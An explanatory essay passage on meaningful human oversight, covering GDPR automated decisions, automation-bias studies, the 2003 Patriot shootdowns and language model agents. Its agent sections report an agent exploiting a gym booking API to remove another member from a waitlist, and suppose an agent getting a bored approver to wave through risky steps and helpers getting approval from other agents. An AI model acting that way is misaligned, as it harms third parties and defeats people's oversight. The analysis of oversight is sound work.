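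A collective claim against Uber, WIE International, argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software assigns each ride to a driver and sets the driver's pay for it. No employee could sensibly review each of these choices in the seconds available. If a court agrees that they are significant decisions, Uber would have to rely on an exception, most obviously that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers.

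### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached through profiling. The provision has been fully in force since February 5, 2026.

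The Act writes the regulators' idea of meaningful involvement into law, but loosens the rules on decisions made without it. According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank may generally let software refuse loans as long as the bank informs applicants, lets them respond and contest the refusal, and has a person intervene if they ask. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

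For human involvement to be meaningful under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion to change the result. This has to happen for every decision, before it takes effect. Checking an occasional sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO's consultation on the draft, announced in ICO (2026), closed on May 29.

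The draft is less clear about people who set the rules in advance. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the ICO considers that a person made the decision and the machine applies it. But the ICO also says designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement. The employer's spreadsheet that rejects every applicant with fewer than 20 points could fit either description. Its rejections probably count as automated decisions in the ICO's sense, because awarding points for experience and education evaluates people, while checking the type of a payment card does not. If so, data protection law covers the spreadsheet even though the AI Act does not.

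British ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement. This power could give companies more certainty, but a minister could also use it to approve a fairly nominal review.

The intelligence services have a much looser test. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an analyst approves every recommendation without reading it, the decisions are still not entirely automated, because the analyst could have rejected them. By this standard the soldier with the red box would count as involved, even if asleep during the countdown.

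### Proposals to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendments to the AI Act passed separately in July 2026, but those to the GDPR have taken longer. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something more permissive. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision instead. This would change when solely automated decisions are allowed, but not the test for whether a decision is solely automated.

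Member states resisted the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, had dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that it had a negotiating mandate by June. That month, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In the latest account, from about August, the transatlantic business group EACCNY reported that Parliament had not yet adopted a position and that the existing rules remained fully in force until the institutions agreed on a text.

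### How much reliance is enough

None of these proposals would settle how strongly a person must rely on a score before the score becomes the decision. The SCHUFA judgment refers to a lender that draws "strongly" on a score, to a score with "a determining role", and to refusals "in almost all cases". These descriptions differ, because a bank might give a score more weight than anything else and still lend to 40 percent of the people who score badly. The Court did not say whether the score would then count as the decision, since the bank in that case almost never lent to people with bad scores.

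Like the soldier's log of 400 approvals, the refusal rate is a poor measure by itself, because careless and careful officers could both produce it. A better test is whether the same applicant would have received a different answer with a different score.

A bank's own records can sometimes show whether the score or the officers are deciding. If the cut-off is 60, applicants who score 59 and 61 should be almost equally creditworthy. If officers refuse 90 percent of those with 59 and 25 percent of those with 61, the score is determining the outcome for most applicants near the cut-off. If they refuse 60 percent and 55 percent, they are mostly going by something else. This comparison can be made without knowing which loans were good, but it works only where there is a cut-off and enough applicants on either side of it.

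The people whom Article 22 protects cannot see what the reviewer does. A rejected applicant knows only about their own refusal. Companies also have a reason to overstate the reviewer's role, because meaningful involvement takes the decision outside Article 22, and the applicant then loses the Article's right to contest it. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". It also cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, and only 2 percent reported no oversight. These answers are self-reported and are little evidence of how thorough the checks are. Chambers reports that the ICO looked at recruitment and found that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

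Whether a person's involvement counts depends partly on whether the company can prove it. The GDPR requires whoever controls the data to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the Court repeated this in SCHUFA. Dutch civil procedure normally puts the burden of proof on the party making a claim, and a lecture slide on Zwenneblog (2023) raises the question of whether the Uber ruling partly reversed it. The ruling seems to have had a similar effect in practice, since the lack of concrete examples counted against Uber. In its draft, the ICO likewise tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision.

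Review times are among the most useful records. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. If the log shows that most files were open for only five seconds, the reviewer could not have considered them properly. Longer times prove less, because a file can be open on the screen while the reviewer does something else.

Regulators need to compare override rates with the software's errors. Suppose software recommends 10,000 refusals, reviewers reverse ten of them, and a later audit finds that 500 were wrong. The reviewers missed at least 490 mistakes, which is good evidence that they were accepting whatever the software recommended. A company that expects regulators to look at override rates could tell its staff to overturn a few cases a week, so the reasons for each reversal matter more than the number. Reversals based on information the software did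 not have, such as a new job or a mistaken identity, are hard to fake in large numbers.

Such records help a credit agency less, because its customers hold them. SCHUFA could require banks to report how often they lend at each score, but otherwise it may not know which of its scores count as decisions.

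## How well people supervise machines: evidence on nominal and real decisions

Regulators checking whether a human reviewer really decides have to rely on company records, and they rarely know which of the machine's recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know because they plant the errors themselves, and accident investigators can often work it out afterwards. Evidence from experiments and accident investigations suggests that people catch some of a machine's mistakes, miss many others and add some of their own.

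### A thousand recommendations

In an invented example, software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 of them wrong. One person reviews and signs them all.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 882 | 70 | 952 |
| Reviewer rejects | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reviewer signed 1,000 decisions and changed 48 of them. Thirty of the changes corrected a mistake and 18 introduced one, so errors fell from 100 to 88. The reviewer could sometimes tell wrong recommendations from right ones, rejecting 30 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones. But the reviewer approved the other 70 wrong recommendations, and those signatures made no difference to the result.

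The 952 unchanged cases are harder to interpret. Someone who studies a correct recommendation and agrees with it has arguably decided the case, even though the software alone would have produced the same outcome.

Suppose the supplier improves the software so that only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer still rejects right and wrong ones at the same rates as before. The reviewer now catches three mistakes and makes about 20, leaving around 27 errors where the software alone would have made 10. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes when the software is wrong less than about 6 percent of the time. Review could still be worthwhile if some errors are much worse than others. At the guard post, rejecting a correct recommendation to fire might let a hostile drone through, while accepting a wrong one might destroy a surveyor's drone or an airliner.

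### Wrong advice about aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

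Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a little knowledge making people overconfident. People who had done well in practice rounds also changed their answers less often. These figures include changes that improved the answer.

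In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, everyone could check the advice against a visible guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the comparison group switched to it an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

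Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, the two surveys were three years apart, and the comparison group came from nine countries. Knowledge of AI did not predict errors once the analysis controlled for group. The cadets seem to have handled wrong advice better, but the study cannot show which part of their selection or education was responsible.

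The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include rounds in which someone had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The percentages are shares of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, roughly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice.

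Real supervisors may do worse than these participants. The participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, while the soldier at the guard post sees the word "hostile" first. The advice was also wrong much more often than a useful system's would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Both experiments used scripted recommendations, so they are evidence of how people respond to advice labelled "AI", but only weak evidence of how well anyone would supervise a current model.

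### Biased advice about people

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. The participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy design team, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but participants' own biases still influenced them.

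The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an earlier summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which sounds like a different result but may be compatible with this one. If each choice was between two applicants, people who ignored the advice completely would still have agreed with it about half the time.

On either description, the overseers did not filter out the discrimination. They resemble a reviewer who rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. This is not very surprising, because a single biased recommendation can look reasonable. If software ranks a man slightly above a woman with similar qualifications, a recruiter may see nothing wrong, and the pattern becomes visible only across hundreds of cases. One purpose of human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is to protect fundamental rights, but the Commission's own research suggests that someone who reviews one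 file at a time is badly placed to do this.

### Taking back control of a car

The user of a level 3 car has to start driving again after a period of doing something else, which is harder than judging a recommendation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people travel at motorway speed in a simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no urgency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally longer if they had been busy with another task. A transition period of ten seconds would therefore be enough for many drivers but too short for the slowest, although some of the slowest might have hurried in an emergency.

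*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the alert was a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. The studies mostly measured the time until drivers touched the controls, which can be well before they understand the traffic around them.

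In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) expected such handovers to go badly, arguing that people who stop controlling a system directly are slower to notice problems and act on them, and that their skills fade. Hawley was a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience of air defence systems, much of it with Patriot, a missile system whose crews had about a minute to act.

### Patriot in 2003

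During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 22 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three crew members in all. Patriot tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and launches interceptors at them. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

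The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The aircraft's identification system did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile.

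The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they reflected missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was thought to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had followed their rules of engagement, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

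The crew made a decision in the sense that they could have held fire, and the Tornado would probably have survived if they had. But they had very little reason to hold fire, because they lacked the only information that contradicted the software.

After this accident, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but Patriot stayed in automatic mode. On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare and apparently believed that the decision to fire was still to come. But in automatic mode the order was enough to launch an interceptor, because the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.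 The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relies on a summary from US Central Command, gives a simpler account. Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts are consistent if investigators treated the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire. Hawley also writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, whereas Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The recommendation may have gone no further.

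The Defense Science Board (2005) considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success overall because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But its largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

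Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. A crew who knew the error rate would be that high might well have hesitated to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify targets, but that the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because their errors followed from choices that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

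### Who answers when supervision fails

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that a person keep discretion over the outcome, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the protection that any of these policies assume. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they reassure the public that a flawed tool is safe and shift accountability from the officials who chose it to the frontline staff who operate it.

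Much of Green's evidence comes from courts and policing. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output is a common remedy, but it sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

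Green also criticises *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. That is a good objection to the court's reasoning, although a score could reasonably change the outcome in a few close cases without determining any sentence by itself.

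Some of this evidence is weaker than Green suggests. A judge who detains a defendant against the software's advice has not necessarily made a mistake, because nobody can observe what that defendant would have done if released. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. The tools are also now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The argument about false reassurance depends less on the technology. An agency that is unwilling to run a tool unsupervised should have to show that its supervisors can catch the errors it is worried about.

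Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for an accident while the technology and the organisation behind it escape scrutiny. The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern, as does Boeing's early emphasis on what the 737 MAX pilots should have done.

The Patriot case is more mixed. The recommended reprimand would have blamed the tactical director, who had misunderstood an awkward arrangement of standby launchers and automatic fire. But the two published inquiries either found many causes or cleared the crew, and nobody seems to have been formally punished. One could therefore make the opposite complaint, that three people died and no one was held accountable.

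Philosophers call this kind of problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper argues that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns from experience, its maker and operator may both be unable to do so. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the programmer may not have been able to foresee it, the commander did not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

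Elish and Sparrow can both be right about the same accident. Elish worries that in practice institutions put too much blame on the nearest person, while Sparrow worries that they could not fairly blame anyone. An organisation with no obvious culprit may find it convenient to blame the operator.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that responsibility lies with the commander who knowingly risked using an unpredictable weapon. By similar reasoning, the Patriot accidents did not create a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The software followed rules that engineers had written, tests had revealed its weakness, and Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. People could have foreseen the accidents, but the relevant knowledge and authority were spread across two decades and many offices.

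### What makes review better

People also make terrible mistakes without machines, so comparing a supervised machine's decisions with perfect ones is unfair. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but the target was wrong. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to make the final decision in close combat. People can also wrongly overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

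A fair test would compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but argues that people are bad at knowing when to depart from it. The two together may therefore be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the machine alone.

The evidence on training is encouraging but limited. The cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the comparison group, though perhaps for reasons other than training. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Both findings can hold, because training could reduce the errors without eliminating them. The type of training probably matters a good deal. Patriot crews had completed their training, but it consisted largely of rote drills. Hawley recommends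 difficult cases that teach operators when the system is likely to be wrong. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

The accidents more strongly support giving supervisors **independent information**. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a link that could have shown them the aircraft was friendly. In the easier rounds, the cadets could check every feature of the aircraft. More sources help only if they don't share the same mistake. The battery crews that tracked the F/A-18 shared a mistake and reassured one another, as did the observers in Ramos's platoon.

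More time would probably have saved the Tornado, and drivers who are busy with something else need more of it. But people struggle to stay alert during long periods of uneventful monitoring. After the Patriot accidents, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley largely answers that organisations should not expect this of them. Adding a person to watch a reliable machine all day may therefore achieve very little, even if the person is capable and well trained.

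Interface design can prevent some errors that training would not. A warning that "ready" meant "fire" might have saved the F/A-18's pilot, and the British inquiry led to a recommendation that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of identification failure. But the research on explanations shows that putting more information on the screen does not always help.

A reviewer also needs **a reason to disagree**. In interviews reported by the European Commission, the professionals in the Italian and German study said they put their company's interests before fairness. Employers would have had to tell them when to override the AI, and accept the resulting delay or lost business, because better screens or longer deadlines would not have changed those priorities.

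Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that human oversight of it works and submit that evidence for public approval. Agencies could plant known errors among real cases, then count how many the reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly change, as in the table of 1,000. This test would not show whether reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Patriot's testers had found the system's misclassifications, but the crews who had to catch them in combat did not know about them.

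## Language model agents: where the decision sits

In most of these experiments, people reviewed one recommendation at a time. A language model agent may take hundreds of steps its user never sees, and the most important choice may not be in any step the user approves.

Suppose a manager at a software company tells an agent to remove unused cloud resources, meaning rented servers and storage that the company no longer needs. The agent writes a plan that treats anything nobody has opened for 90 days as unused. It starts four helper agents, one for each part of the company's account. Together they make 300 tool calls (single actions, such as listing files or deleting a server) and show the manager 12 approval prompts. The ninth prompt is for deleting 23 storage volumes with no activity for 90 days. The manager approves all 12. One of the volumes holds the only backup of the customer database,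 which nobody had opened because nobody had needed it. Two weeks later the database fails, and the company cannot restore it.

The decision point for the backup was the ninth prompt, because the agent would not have deleted the volume without approval. But the more important choice came earlier, when the agent interpreted "unused" as "not opened for 90 days". That rule suits old test servers but not backups, which companies keep but hope never to need. The manager may have seen the rule in the plan without noticing the problem, or may not have read the plan.

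### Applying the older concepts

The manager's instruction named a class of things, like an order to destroy every tank of a certain model, so by the Pentagon's test the agent selected what to delete. But if the ninth prompt listed the 23 volumes by name, the manager approved a discrete group, and the deletion looks semi-autonomous. If the prompt gave only the number of volumes and the 90-day rule, the manager approved another class. Even with a list of names, the manager might not have recognized the backup, since a volume's name is often just a string of letters and digits.

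The terms for cars fit less well. Nobody had given the agent an operational design domain, such as "test accounts only", so there was no boundary at which it should have stopped. Nobody had trained the manager to take over either. Unlike a level 3 car, the agent can wait overnight for an answer without risking a collision. But it will send a useful question only if the model identifies something as doubtful, and here the model had wrongly classified the backup as rubbish.

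No one in the company has a role like that of the pilot in command. The manager could start and stop the agent, a database engineer knew what the volumes were for, and a finance director may have demanded the savings. Giving one of them final authority over deletions would settle who could have refused, but that person might still lack important information. The Lion Air captain had final authority but did not know about the relevant software. Under the EU's test for drones, the agent would not count as autonomous, because the manager could intervene throughout.

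Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because deleting a storage volume is not a decision about a person. Customers may lose years of records, but nobody assessed them or refused them anything. Under other parts of the GDPR, however, the accidental destruction of personal data can be a data breach, which the company may have to report to its regulator within 72 hours, whether a person or software caused it.

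### Agents under the AI Act

The agent is clearly an AI system under the EU AI Act, but it is probably not a high-risk one. The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. An agent that cuts storage costs at a software company does not protect anything, so it is hard to describe as a safety component. If so, Article 14's human oversight requirements would not apply to it, even after December 2027, and the company would have few duties as its deployer.

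The Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat the main agent and its helpers as one system. A more basic difficulty is that the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, but an agent can adopt new purposes during a task.

Suppose the manager had asked the agent to reduce cloud spending. The agent might find that a few employees account for most of the cost, rank staff by how productively they use their servers, and recommend whose access to cut. Evaluating workers' performance is a high-risk purpose under Annex III. But the provider may have sold the agent for managing servers, and the manager asked only for savings. A regulator could reply that the provider should have foreseen this use, or that the manager adopted the purpose by acting on the ranking. Both replies are plausible, but the Act's definition of purpose is written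 for cases where a person chose the purpose before the system started work.

If the agent did count as high-risk, the requirement that a person can stop it would be harder to meet than for a tool that ranks CVs. A stop button would have to stop every helper and leave the account in a safe state. Stopping halfway could be worse than finishing, for example if a helper had deleted an old copy of a database but not yet made the new one.

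Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. These duties concern the model across all its uses, so they might lead a supplier to test whether its model deletes things too readily, but they would not establish who deleted this backup.

### Goals in words and permissions by inference

An engineer who writes a clean-up script has to define "unused" in code, so a colleague can find the line and ask its author about it. The manager gave the agent a goal in ordinary words and left it to define "unused" itself. The agent also chose its own sub-goals, such as finding old volumes, checking their last use and freeing space. Each followed reasonably from the one before, and the harm came from a step nobody had specifically asked for.

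The instruction also left the agent to infer what it was permitted to do. Permission to remove unused resources surely includes permission to list them. Whether it includes switching off a setting that protects a volume from deletion, or using a password that the agent finds in a file, is less clear. The account's technical permissions may allow actions that the instruction does not, because companies often grant more access than a task needs.

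American agency law has a test for human employees who face the same uncertainty. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on the principal's words and conduct. An employee who deleted the backup would probably fail this test, since few people would believe that a manager wanted to delete the only copy of the customer database. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as incapable of being an agent in this sense. A court can use the test as an analogy, but it would have to ask what a reasonable person would have believed, because the software's own beliefs have no legal standing.

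An agent can also do something its user had no power to authorise. Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, reports that a man asked an agent to improve his position on the waitlist for a popular gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed another member from the list. The man had set the goal, but the agent chose a means he may never have considered. He could not have authorised it anyway, because the other member's place was not his to cancel.

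### What users see and approve

Most public evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with models that customers use through its public interface. Claude Code requires the user to approve each action by default, but users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40 percent.

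Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is probably partly right, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Not all of these interruptions are supervision in the sense a regulator would care about.

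Watching also works poorly for quick, irreversible steps. A user who checks the screen every few minutes can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong program, but could be too late to stop it from deleting a volume, which may take less than a second. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

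In a sample of 998,481 tool calls through the public interface, 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The 73 percent figure is hard to interpret because "in some way" does not specify which steps the person saw. Some human involvement appeared in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, where it might seem more necessary. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere. The data end in early 2026, so they may understate how long agents now work alone.

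If 0.8 percent of the 300 calls in the cloud task were irreversible, that would be two or three calls. A clean-up job would have more, because its purpose is to delete things. Even so, 12 prompts could be enough if they covered the right steps and showed what was at stake. The manager needed one prompt stating that a volume held the only copy of the customer database, and could have skipped most of the others with little loss.

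According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Like the soldier's 400 approvals, this figure does not by itself show carelessness. If each prompt independently had a 93 percent chance of approval, 42 percent of users would approve all 12 in the cloud task, so it is not unusual that the manager did. Neither source reports how many of the approved requests were wrong.

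Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This is useful because the user, unlike the agent, does not see every step. But only 11 percent of its pauses were to get approval before acting, and the model cannot pause over a risk it does not detect.

### Delegation between agents

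When the main agent starts four helpers, it passes on its own version of the manager's instruction. The helper that deleted the backup may have received only the 90-day rule and a list of volumes. It applied the rule correctly. The main agent never looked at the backup, and the helper never saw the original instruction, so neither had all the information needed to notice the mistake.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as the person or AI that makes the initial request, so a main agent that delegates work to helper agents is their user. This definition is a natural way to describe the software, but it weakens the human oversight that the levels of autonomy seem to provide. A helper that needs its user's approval before deleting anything could get it from the main agent without any person knowing. A company that wants human approval therefore has to specify that the approver must be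 human.

Longer chains make the events harder to reconstruct. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes a person giving a task to an agent that divides the work among thousands of others. Weinstock argues that no human can easily reconstruct the decisions by the end. He is right to worry about the effort involved, although software can log every message between agents, while offices rarely log conversations. The harder problem is that even a complete log may contain no point at which anyone weighed the loss of the backup. One helper measured the backup's age, another part of the system put it on a list, and the manager approved the list.

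### Levels, certificates and checkpoints

Feng and colleagues' five levels show how the clean-up might have gone if the company had designed the manager's role differently.

| User's role | How the clean-up would run | Would the manager have noticed the backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The manager chooses what to delete, and the agent looks things up on request | Probably, while going through the volumes |
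| Collaborator | The manager and the agent edit the plan and share the work | Probably, if the manager took on the storage |
| Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the manager for advice and preferences | If the agent asked what "unused" should mean |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or wants to do something consequential | Only if the prompt singled it out |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the manager has a log and an emergency off-switch | Only by reading the log in time |

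The manager in the example was an approver. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may approve without thinking, and that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also raise the possibility that an agent with its own goals could exploit a bored user to get risky steps approved. The consultant's role might have been the best fit, since answering one question about what counts as unused would have taken the manager a minute and addressed the mistake.

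The same level name can mean different things on different scales. Lassiter and Bent describe an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names each level after the AI's role, so its "consultant" is an AI that a person consults, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is a person whom the AI consults. A supplier that promised a "consultant-level" agent could therefore mean either of two different products.

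Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. This would give agents something like an operational design domain. Testers would assign the level by measuring how much help an agent needs from a user to reach a set success rate. That seems the wrong measure for the cloud task, where the agent was right about 22 of the 23 volumes, almost 96 percent, without help. A certifier with a threshold of 95 percent would conclude that it could work alone.

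Singapore's approach is less exact but may be more useful to the company. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework to guide organisations that use agents. The government updated it on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they obtain from others.

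The part on human accountability calls for checkpoints where a person must approve significant actions. The cloud task had 12 such checkpoints. Limiting risks in advance would have protected the backup better, because an agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete one, even if its user is inattentive. The company could also have had the agent switch off unused resources and keep them for 30 days before deleting them. That would move the decision point to the end of the 30 days. The database failed after two weeks, so the backup would still have been there.

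### Contracts and chatbots

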